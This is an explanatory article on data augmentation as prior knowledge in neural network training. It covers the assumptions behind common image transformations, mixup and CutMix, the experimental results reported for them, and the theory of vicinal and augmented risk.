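# Data augmentation as prior knowledge in neural network training

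## What data augmentation is and why a network needs prior knowledge

Data augmentation means training a neural network on randomly transformed copies of its examples, usually with their original labels. A program that trains an image classifier might mirror a photograph of a cat, shift it by a few pixels or alter its colours, and still label the result "cat". Researchers also use the method for speech and text, and *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) already described it as almost ubiquitous in deep learning.

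Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored photos of cats. Whoever chooses to mirror the photos supplies the judgement that a mirrored cat is still a cat. That judgement is prior knowledge because it comes from outside the training set. The copies contain no new observations of cats, though augmentation is usually explained as giving the network more data.

### Many functions fit the same examples

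A classifier is a function $f_w$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class. The letter $w$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training looks for weights that make the training loss small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from that label. A small training loss is only a means. The aim is generalisation, which is good performance on images outside the training set, and researchers estimate it on a separate test set. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, gave a rule of thumb for the gap between the two error rates:

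$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k\,(h/n)^{\alpha}$$

Here $h$ is the effective capacity of the network (roughly, how many different labellings it could fit), $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. The gap shrinks with more examples and grows with more capacity.

A finite training set does not single out one function. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a few data points on a straight line. A high-order polynomial can pass through all of them with many different settings of its coefficients, and the resulting curves differ elsewhere. Similarly, if every cat in a set of training photographs faces left, a function that recognizes cats facing either way and a function that recognizes only left-facing cats can both have zero training loss. More computation on the same photographs cannot determine which function is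 right. Deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026), so every prediction depends on an assumption about how the data are structured.

Such an assumption is called an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whom *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes as calling bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) lists architectures, optimisers, losses and regularisers as sources of inductive bias. A regulariser is anything in training that discourages solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly.

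An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows how much a network depends on prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks of similar size, between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With augmentation and other explicit regularisers switched off, all of the networks classified the training images perfectly. On the test images, a network with one fully connected hidden layer, in which every unit takes input from every pixel, scored 50.5%, while a small version of Inception, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, scored 85.8%. Their identical accuracy on the training images could not have revealed this 35-point difference.

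Zhang and colleagues then replaced the labels with random ones. The small Inception network again reached 100% on the training images but scored 9.8% on the test images, which is chance level. So the network could represent functions that fit the training images but were useless on new ones, and something other than limited capacity must have led it to a good function when the labels were real. Later authors accept the result but disagree about how surprising it is. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle about generalisation. Wilson thinks it never required new theory, since a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, behaves the same way. On Wilson's account, a learner can safely have a very large space of functions as long as it also has a soft preference among them.

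### Invariance and equivariance

Write $T$ for a transformation of the image, such as a shift of ten pixels to the right or a left-to-right mirroring. A network is invariant to $T$ if its output stays the same when $T$ acts on the input:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

A cat classifier ought to be invariant to small shifts and to mirroring. A network that draws a box around the cat ought not to be, because the box should move ten pixels to the right along with the cat. That second behaviour is equivariance, in which the output changes in a fixed, predictable way:

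$$f(Tx) = T' f(x)$$

Here $T'$ is the matching change of the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ changes nothing.

A transformation is label-preserving if it does not change the correct label of an example. Shifting a cat photograph by ten pixels is label-preserving, but shifting it so far that the cat leaves the frame is not. The set of all versions of a photograph that the chosen transformations can produce is called its orbit. If the transformations are label-preserving, one labelled photograph determines the correct label for its whole orbit, which is why augmentation reduces the amount of labelled data a network needs.

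### One training step with augmentation

An augmented training step differs from an ordinary one only in its second and third stages.

1. Draw an image $x$ and its label $y$ ("cat") at random from the training set.
2. Draw a transformation $T$ at random. In the "light" scheme that Hernández-García and König tested, this means a possible horizontal flip plus horizontal and vertical shifts of up to a tenth of the image's size.
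3. Apply it, which gives a new array of pixels $Tx$.
4. Keep the label $y$.
5. Compute the loss on the altered image and move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(Tx), y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

In practice, each training step averages the gradients from a batch of images, each with its own random transformation. On the next pass through the data, the program draws a new $T$ for the same cat image, so the network rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice. Over many steps, training reduces the augmented risk, which is the loss averaged over both the examples and their random transformations.

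The network's outputs on the cat and the mirrored cat become similar only because both images have the same label. The procedure never compares the two outputs. Augmentation therefore encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, especially on images unlike those in the training set.

A thousand altered copies of existing photographs are less useful for training than a thousand new photographs. Hernández-García and König point out that random transformations can supply a virtually unlimited number of samples, but these samples are not independent of one another, so the effective gain in examples is smaller than the number generated and hard to analyse.

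### Other ways to supply the same knowledge

More real data would serve the same purpose as prior knowledge. For example, enough photographs of cats facing right would rule out a function that recognises only left-facing ones. According to the chapter *Tangent distance*, many algorithms provably reach the optimal solution with near-infinite data and computing power, but those conditions seldom hold, so prior knowledge matters.

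A designer can also put the knowledge into the architecture. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of the image. LeCun and colleagues explained that if the cat moves, the map of filter responses moves by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. A convolutional layer is therefore equivariant to shifts even before training. ResNet, a widely used CNN, adds shortcuts that carry a signal past groups of layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. The vision transformer (ViT) has much less of this spatial structure. It cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention, which computes from the patches how much each one should influence the others.

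Another option is to add a penalty to the loss that grows when transforming the input changes the output. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri and colleagues built such a penalty from the derivatives of the network's output. In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, Leen later worked out how closely training on transformed examples corresponds to such a penalty.

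Augmentation takes the least engineering of these methods. It requires only a program that can produce the altered image, not a special architecture or derivatives of the transformation.

### Hints, virtual examples and distorted digits

Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech gave the idea a general form around 1990 under the name "hints". *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defines a hint as any known property of the function to be learned, or formally as a set of functions that contains that function. An invariance hint consists of pairs $(x, x')$, such as a picture and its shifted version, on which the true function takes equal values. The error of a network $g$ on one pair is $(g(x) - g(x'))^2$. Training alternates between batches of labelled examples and batches of pairs, and a designer can emphasise a hint by presenting more of its pairs instead of scaling up its error.

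A network can learn that position does not matter from unlabelled pairs of images showing the same object in different positions. Abu-Mostafa (1995) explained in *Scientific American* that even pictures of a chair can teach this hint to a tree recogniser, because the hint requires only that the output stay constant as the chair moves. Augmentation in the ordinary sense is narrower, since it attaches the correct label to every copy.

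The same article describes a test of whether the content of a hint matters. Abu-Mostafa's group trained networks to trade the US dollar against four other currencies and added a symmetry hint: if a price pattern predicts a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the other currency's history should predict a rise in that currency. Profits rose in all four markets. A hint made of random information had no effect, and a deliberately false one quickly made performance worse. The article gives no figures, but these controls separate the value of the knowledge from any general benefit of extra training examples.

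Other researchers were by then distorting the labelled examples themselves. Simard and colleagues cite Baird's 1990 work for this "distortion model" and name two drawbacks. The user has to choose how large the distortions are and how many copies to make. Learning is also slow, because each copy is so similar to its original that it carries little new information.

Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998), in *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, explicitly tied the practice to prior knowledge. They proposed using what is already known about a domain to make up for a shortage of training examples. One way to do this is to create "virtual examples" from the real ones, which enlarges the effective training set. This requires knowing which changes leave the label correct, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat. They showed that in some contexts creating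 virtual examples is mathematically equivalent to expressing the same knowledge as a regulariser, which they took as a sign that the strategy was well founded. They also warned that creating virtual examples for real recognition tasks is "highly nontrivial".

LeCun and colleagues published their digit experiments in the same issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. They added 540,000 distorted images to MNIST, their training set of 60,000 handwritten digits, by shifting, scaling, squeezing and shearing the originals. They did not lengthen training, so their convolutional network, LeNet-5, processed each image only about twice. The test errors were as follows.

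| Network | Original digits only | With distorted digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Fully connected, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Fully connected, 300 and 100 hidden units | 3.05% | 2.50% |
| Fully connected, 1,000 and 150 hidden units | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| LeNet-5 (CNN) | 0.95% | 0.8% |

Training on distorted digits removed between 16% and 23% of each network's errors. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of these error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, so LeNet-5's improvement alone would be weak evidence, but all five networks improved. LeNet-5 trained without distorted digits still did far better than any fully connected network trained with them, so the distorted copies, at least in that quantity, were no substitute for convolution. Straightening slanted digits beforehand also helped the 300-unit network more than adding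 distorted copies did, cutting its error rate from 4.7% to 1.6%. This fits Abu-Mostafa's earlier remark that building in an invariance directly, where feasible, gives the full benefit of the hint.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented the CNN now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Hernández-García and König count augmentation among the critical components of both AlexNet and ResNet. In 2018 they compared its effect with that of two general-purpose regularisers, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). Across three CNN designs and three image collections, weight decay and dropout together improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% relative to a network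 with neither. Flips and small shifts alone improved it by 8.5%, and combining them with weight decay and dropout improved it by 7.9%. These averages exclude one network that weight decay and dropout made worse on ImageNet, and the gains varied considerably between cases.

They attribute the difference to domain knowledge, which augmentation uses and the other two methods lack. They also object to Zhang and colleagues classing augmentation with weight decay as an explicit regulariser, because augmentation draws on domain knowledge and does not reduce the network's capacity. The 2016 results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that this knowledge is valuable. Random crops raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.8% to 89.3%, while weight decay alone raised it to 86.0%. But the gap between that network and the fully connected one was about ten times the gain from cropping. The two networks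 differ in depth and other respects besides convolution, so built-in spatial structure does not account for all of the gap. Neither study included a vision transformer, which researchers introduced in 2020.

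## What each image transformation assumes

An image augmentation program draws a few random numbers to set how far an image shifts, grows or changes colour. The prior knowledge is in the ranges of those numbers, which are chosen on the assumption that a photograph keeps its label under any change within them. For each range, there is some task where this assumption is false.

### Random resized crop

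This crop cuts out a rectangle of random size, shape and position and resizes it to the network's input size. Let the image have height $H$ and width $W$. With its default settings, PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop*, the version in a common deep-learning library, works like this:

1. Draw an area share $s$ uniformly between 0.08 and 1.
2. Draw an aspect ratio $r$ (width divided by height) between 3/4 and 4/3, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so that wide and tall crops are equally likely.
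3. Set the crop's width to $\sqrt{sHWr}$ and its height to $\sqrt{sHW/r}$.
4. If this rectangle does not fit inside the image, draw again. After ten failures, use a central crop.
5. Draw the position uniformly from all those where the rectangle fits.
6. Resize the crop, typically to 224 by 224 pixels.

A photograph 500 pixels wide and 400 high, for example, has 200,000 pixels, so the smallest share is 16,000 pixels. With $r = 1$, the crop is a square of about 126 by 126, and resizing enlarges it 1.8 times in each direction. With $r = 4/3$, the same share gives a crop 146 pixels wide and 110 high, and resizing it to a square makes everything in it a third taller relative to its width.

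A small crop from a photograph of a cat on a sofa may contain one ear, or only a cushion, but the label is still "cat". The crop therefore assumes that position, size and slight stretching do not matter, and that any part of the picture is enough to determine the label. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) split the crop into a shift and a change of scale, and calculated that a crop covering 8% of the image can make an object about 12.5 times larger in area.

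The assumption that a part can take the label of the whole object fails when the part has its own class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, give the example of ImageNet's classes "car" and "wheel". A small crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, and a network trained on such crops tends to classify pictures of wheels as "car".

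The usual settings come from *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced the Inception network. The paper reports that the 8% bound and the two aspect ratios worked very well, but it does not derive them, and it adds that the team had changed its sampling too often to give definitive guidance.

In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) found that the TensorFlow library had implemented the crop differently for nine years, unnoticed. Its code draws the height uniformly instead of the area, which makes small crops more common. When the crop's share of the image area is bounded between 0.08 and 1, roughly 30% of TensorFlow's crops cover less than a quarter of the image, against 18% of PyTorch's. Chou then trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet with various crop distributions and training lengths. The table gives accuracy on held-out photographs with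 PyTorch's version of the crop, for three lower bounds on the area share.

| Passes through the training set | Lower bound 2.5% | Lower bound 10% | Lower bound 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| 90 | 76.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 300 | 79.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

The best crop range shifts from mild to severe as training gets longer. The photographs are the same in every row, so the best range must depend on more than the photographs. Chou tentatively suggests that severe crops make the network take longer to memorise its examples, which matters only if training lasts long enough for memorisation to happen. The smallest crops seem to determine how strong the augmentation is, since crop-area distributions of different shapes gave similar accuracy when the smallest 5% of their crops fell below the same area. These results all come from one architecture and one dataset.

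### Horizontal flip

Here the program tosses a coin and, on heads, reverses the order of the pixel columns. A classifier needs the mirror image to belong to the same class. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, identify a stronger assumption behind the practice, namely that the mirror image is as probable as the original:

$$D(x) = D(Tx)$$

Mirroring an image can preserve its label but produce a picture unlike those found in practice. For example, a photograph of a cat beside a shop sign still shows a cat after mirroring, but hardly any real photograph contains backward lettering. The network therefore spends some of its training on pictures it will not encounter in use.

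Mirroring an image makes its label wrong if the class depends on left and right. For example, it turns the letter "b" into a "d". In a normal chest X-ray, the heart lies mostly on the patient's left, so the mirrored X-ray looks like one of dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies on the right.

Lin and colleagues tested the equation directly. If it held, no classifier could correctly tell original photographs from mirrored ones more than half the time. They trained a ResNet on some 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, each paired with its mirror image, and it classified 92% of new images correctly. It relied partly on traces of JPEG compression near the edges of the images. Accuracy fell to 80% with random crops, which weaken those traces, and to 74% after the researchers removed photographs containing text. The remaining cues included wristwatches, which people mostly wear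 on the left, and the side on which shirts button.

On Flickr photographs, whose subjects are more varied, the same networks scored 59%, or 55% without text. Photographs of people are therefore clearly not mirror-symmetric. General photographs may be closer to symmetric, though some of the drop in score must come from testing the networks on an unfamiliar collection.

### Rotation

Rotation turns each image by a random angle. Rotating by a small angle, say up to 15 degrees, assumes only that people do not always hold the camera level. Turning a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, so a program that rotates digits through the full circle will label some 9s as 6s and some 6s as 9s.

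In astronomy the wider assumption is reasonable, because a galaxy has no right way up. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) describes a pipeline that rotates half of its images by up to 45 degrees in either direction, trims the empty corners, and then applies a horizontal flip and a vertical flip, each with probability 0.5.

Everyday photographs have a right way up. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of training a network to ignore it. They trained ResNets without labels by making the outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph similar, then tested how much information a simple classifier could recover from those outputs. Adding rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to the alterations reduced accuracy at identifying the angle of a rotated photograph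 from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy at identifying objects also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. They note that the effect depends on the class, since a rotated flower can look much like the original and a rotated car does not.

Some labels have to rotate with the image. *PineRipeSeg*, a 2026 system that outlines pineapples in field photographs and grades their ripeness, applies every geometric change to the outlines too. The outlines are therefore equivariant (they change with the image) rather than invariant. Updating labels this way can slow training. The network in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026), for example, learns a direction for each pixel of a microscope image. A rotation would require recalculating all of these directions, so the fine-tuning stage uses no geometric changes.

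### Colour change

Colour jitter usually applies up to four random adjustments to an image. Brightness makes every pixel lighter or darker, contrast stretches or compresses the differences between light and dark, saturation moves the image towards or away from grey, and hue shifts all colours around the colour circle. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) gives typical mild ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 for the saturation and contrast factors, with additive shifts of up to 0.1 for brightness and 0.03 for hue. Colour jitter is meant to make the network robust to changes in lighting and colour, on the assumption that these do not alter what the picture shows.

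A fruit's colour often helps determine its label. *PineRipeSeg* leaves out changes of hue and saturation because peel colour indicates ripeness. *An effective citrus ripeness detection model for complex orchard scenarios*, also from 2026, includes colour jitter even though its five grades, from green to fully ripe, depend on the share of yellow peel. *Distilled vision transformers with CNN fusion for robust cashew apple maturity prediction* also changes hue, to prepare the network for different lighting. Lighting does change the colour of a peel, as in an orchard at dusk, but a large enough hue shift makes an unripe fruit look ripe while its label stays "unripe".

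*Feature Dropout* (2022) describes the same problem for bird species and for scenes in which brightness indicates the time of day. The paper also objects more generally that repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any image completely black or white. If a shift never changed the correct label, a hundred shifts in a row would not change it either, and "cat" would still be the correct label for a cat photograph that had turned entirely black. So the assumption can hold only for limited changes to the original photograph. The same argument applies to repeated crops, blurs and erasures.

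### Blur, noise and erased patches

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a randomly chosen width. Gaussian noise adds a separate small random number to each pixel. Both assume that fine detail does not determine the class, which is safe for telling cats from trucks but not for mammograms, where specks of calcium less than a millimetre across can be an early sign of cancer. The assumption is better supported when the disturbance imitates a real one. The galaxy pipeline adds noise like that of the sky, and *PineRipeSeg* uses motion blur because harvesting machinery moves.

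Cutout hides a square of the image. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) centre the square on a random pixel and set everything inside it to zero, the average pixel value after normalisation. Cutout assumes that an object remains recognisable when part of it is hidden. This assumption fails when the square covers the whole object, or the one detail that separates two similar classes.

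The experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the best square was 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, some as similar as maple and oak, the best square was 8 by 8. Larger squares lowered accuracy, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. The square also had to be allowed to extend past the edge of the image. DeVries and Taylor attribute this to the network's need to see some largely intact images. With crops and flips already in use, Cutout reduced an 18-layer ResNet's error from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.46% to 21.96% on CIFAR-100.

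### Mixup and CutMix

All the transformations so far alter one image and keep its label. Mixup blends two images and their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each original label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat image and a dog image combine into one overlaid image with the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The value of $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, which is uniform when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is small, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so one of the two images dominates.

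No invariance is involved, because the correct answer changes along with the input. Mixup assumes instead that between any two examples the output should move in a straight line:

$$f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j) \approx \lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j)$$

Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, which assumes that a network's predictions should change linearly between training examples. Making this assumption requires no knowledge of what the images show, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues present that as an advantage over transformations that require expert knowledge. They defend linearity as one of the simplest possible behaviours. Blending only images with the same label did not produce the gains, so the gains seem to come from the network's behaviour between classes.

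Mixup's assumption can contradict the data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with the inputs −1, 0 and 1 and the targets 1, 0 and 1, which $y = x^2$ fits perfectly. Blending the two outer points equally produces the input 0 with the target 1, but the target for 0 in the data is 0. Mixup therefore pulls a model of the form $b + wx^2$ away from the perfect fit.

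*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a classification problem on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but also proves that mixup does minimise it for sufficiently flexible models under mild conditions on the data. The average of two photographs hardly ever coincides with a third, so a mixed label should rarely contradict the label of a real photograph directly.

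*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a box from one image into another instead of blending the two. It draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, places a box with sides $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ at a random position in a $W \times H$ image, and fills it with the same region of a second image. It then weights the two labels by the area each image occupies. For $\lambda = 0.75$, the box is half as wide and half as high as the picture, so pasting part of a dog photograph into a cat photograph gives the label "0.75 cat, 0.25 dog". This assumes that the evidence for a class is spread evenly over its picture. If the box contains only the lawn behind the dog, the label is still 0.25 dog even though no dog is visible.

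Yun and colleagues compared the methods by training a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with each one, for 300 passes through the data. They also used ordinary crops and flips in every run.

| Added method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.68% |
| Cutout | 22.93% |
| Mixup | 22.58% |
| CutMix | 21.40% |

These are the best results at any point in training, so they slightly overstate how well all four networks perform. Training length mattered for mixup much as it did for crops. In the 2017 experiments with the same type of network, mixup reduced the error by 0.2 points after 90 passes and by 1.5 points after 200.

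### Vicinal risk: one formula for both kinds

A formula that predates mixup by 17 years covers both kinds of augmentation. The aim of learning is a small average loss over the true distribution of images and labels, which nobody knows. The ordinary training loss replaces that distribution with the $n$ training examples, as if no other image could occur. In 2000, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed replacing each example with a small distribution around it, its vicinity. They kept the label fixed. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues let the label vary too, which gives

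$$R_\nu(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\sim \nu(\cdot\,|\,x_i,y_i)}\big[\ell(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y})\big]$$

The symbol $\nu$ stands for the vicinity, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random draws from it. Each method corresponds to a choice of $\nu$:

| Method | Input $\tilde{x}$ | Label $\tilde{y}$ | Random draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | $x_i$ | $y_i$ | none |
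| Noise | $x_i + \varepsilon$ | $y_i$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Crop, flip, rotation, colour, blur, Cutout | $Tx_i$ | $y_i$ | $T$ |
| Mixup | $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ | $\lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$ | $\lambda$ and the partner $j$ |
| CutMix | $x_i$ outside a box, $x_j$ inside it | $\lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$ | the box and the partner $j$ |

For a label-preserving transformation $T$, the vicinity lies within the example's orbit, and $R_\nu$ is the augmented risk. For mixup, the vicinity consists of the line segments joining the example to every other example.

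Chapelle and colleagues argue that success depends on how well the vicinities approximate the true distribution and on how large the space of functions is. If the approximation is good enough, it is safe to search even the space of all possible functions. This matters for deep networks, which can fit random labels.

In a small experiment, they showed how much a good vicinity can help. They surrounded each example in a breast-cancer dataset with Gaussian noise, making it wider where neighbouring examples were far away. With 10 training examples, the resulting linear classifier had an error of 9.6%, against 11.1% for a support vector machine, a standard method of the time. With 80 examples, the advantage shrank to 3.7% against 4.0%, as the classifier relied more on real data and less on the assumption.

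### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

The crop settings of 2014 are still in use. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) trains on ImageNet with random crops that cover 8% to 100% of the image area, with aspect ratios from 3/4 to 4/3. It also flips images horizontally and scales brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, leaving hue unchanged. For the small CIFAR images, it pads each side with four pixels, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and flips half of the results, which DeVries and Taylor already called standard in 2017. Chou trains vision transformers with the random resized crop, mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, and RandAugment, which applies operations picked at random from a fixed list. CutMix is also still in use, and *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examines it on street scenes in which every pixel has a class.

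Recipes for learning without labels rely on more severe changes. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the public ImageNet recipe of DINOv3, a method from Meta that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The recipe adds colour jitter, conversion to grey, blur, horizontal flips and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies the crops of the original DINO method to street-view images. The large crops cover 40% to 100% of the image area, and the small ones cover 5% to 40%. These crops can distort the proportions of a scene, so the paper also proposes a version that preserves them.

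The right augmentation strength can differ between two stages of training the same network. The cell-image network first learns without labels from crops as small as 5% of the picture, with brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. When it then learns from labelled cells, the recipe limits brightness changes to 5% and otherwise only inverts some images. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* reports that stronger changes at this stage worsened results on validation images and on datasets the network had not trained on.

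## How averaging over transformations reduces error

Training on randomly transformed copies minimises the augmented risk:

$$\bar L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f_w(Tx_i), y_i)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages over the random transformation, so each photograph contributes its mean loss over its orbit. If the loss is 0.2 on a cat photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, the photograph contributes 0.4. A single training step uses the gradient for only one version of the photograph, but averaging that gradient over the random draws gives exactly the gradient of $\bar L$. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) therefore treat augmented training as ordinary training on an averaged loss and work out how the averaging changes the error.

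### Groups and exact invariance

Their theory mostly concerns transformations that form a group. A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. Mirroring and doing nothing form a group of two. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. Rotations of up to 15 degrees do not form a group, because two rotations of 10 degrees make one of 20.

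A group of transformations divides all possible images into separate orbits. Under reflection, for example, a photograph and its mirror image make up one whole orbit.

The main result also requires exact invariance. This means that, for a random image $X$ with label $Y$ and every $T$ in the group, the pair $(TX, Y)$ has the same probability distribution as $(X, Y)$. The transformation must therefore preserve the label, and transformed images must be as common as the originals. Mirroring photographs of people violates the second requirement, as the experiment with Instagram pictures showed.

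### Why averaging lowers the variance

Suppose the weights are fixed. The loss on $n$ random images is then an estimate of the loss on all images, and it varies from one training set to another. Let $h(X)$ be any number computed from a labelled image, such as its loss, and let $\bar h(X) = \mathbb{E}_T\,h(TX)$ be its average over the orbit. Under exact invariance, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bar h(X) = \mathbb{E}\,h(X), \qquad \operatorname{Var}\bar h(X) = \operatorname{Var} h(X) - \mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_T h(TX)\big]$$

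The averaged quantity has the same mean, so averaging adds no bias. Its variance is smaller by the typical variance among the copies of one image. The proof takes three steps:

1. Draw an image $X$ and, independently, a transformation $T$. By exact invariance, $TX$ has the same distribution as $X$, so $h(TX)$ has the same mean and variance as $h(X)$.
2. Average $h(TX)$ over $T$ first and over $X$ second. The result is the mean of $\bar h(X)$, which therefore equals the mean of $h(X)$.
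3. Split the variance of $h(TX)$ into the variance of $\bar h$ between images and the average variance among copies of the same image. Subtracting the second part gives the formula.

In the cat example, the losses 0.2 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.04. If the losses for every photograph had this variance, averaging would lower the variance of the loss per image by 0.04, and the variance of the whole training loss by $0.04/n$. If the network had equal losses on both versions of every photograph, averaging would change nothing.

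The same formula applies to the gradient of the loss, which training uses to find the weights. Chen and colleagues show that averaging makes the learned weights vary less from one training set to another, and that the reduction is larger when the gradient differs more between transformed copies of an image. This result assumes a smooth loss, a single best setting of the weights, and a fixed number of weights while the number of examples grows without limit. Deep networks usually violate these conditions.

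### When the invariance is only approximate

If transformed images are distributed differently from the originals, the means in the formula no longer match. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting bias by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of $h(TX)$ and $h(X)$, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging still removes the variance among copies, so the total error falls only if this reduction exceeds the error added by the bias.

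A two-pixel image shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose the pixels' means differ by $d$ and each pixel has independent noise of variance $s^2$. The task is to estimate both means from $n$ images.

Without flips, the estimate for each pixel is its average over the $n$ images, and its expected squared error is $s^2/n$. With flips, each image counts once as it is and once mirrored, so both estimates equal the average of all $2n$ pixel values. The variance falls to $s^2/(2n)$. But this common estimate aims at the midpoint between the two means, which is $d/2$ away from each of them, and that adds $d^2/4$ to the squared error. Flips therefore help only if

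$$\frac{s^2}{2n} + \frac{d^2}{4} < \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d^2 < \frac{2s^2}{n}$$

With $s = 1$, the difference $d$ must be below 0.2 for 50 images and below 0.02 for 5,000. The table gives the squared errors for $d = 0.1$.

| Images | Without flips | With flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0125 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

Assuming a slightly false symmetry reduces the error by more than a third at 50 images but makes it 13 times as large at 5,000, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. If the symmetry is exact ($d = 0$), flips halve the error at every sample size. Chen and colleagues found the same halving in a simulation with 100 values per image instead of two.

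Adding flipped images biases estimates of pixel means whenever flips change the distribution of images, but it need not bias a classifier, which only has to predict the correct labels. If some setting of the weights classifies every photograph and its mirror image correctly, that setting minimises both the ordinary risk and the augmented risk, even if mirrored shop signs never occur in practice. Bias appears when the transformed copies have wrong labels, or when the network has to give up accuracy on real images to fit the copies.

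### When augmentation uses the copies badly

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, separate these cases. PAC learnability ("probably approximately correct") concerns how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. They consider three settings:

- Some available function fits the original data and all the transformed copies.
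- Some available function fits the originals and those copies that could occur in reality, but it may be wrong on the others.
- No function need fit even the original data perfectly.

In the last two settings, a learner must distinguish originals from copies to achieve the best possible accuracy. Augmentation mixes them, so it cannot be optimal. Suppose the best available classifier is right on every real photograph and wrong on some mirrored shop signs. The augmented risk penalises those harmless errors as heavily as errors on real photographs, so training may produce a worse classifier.

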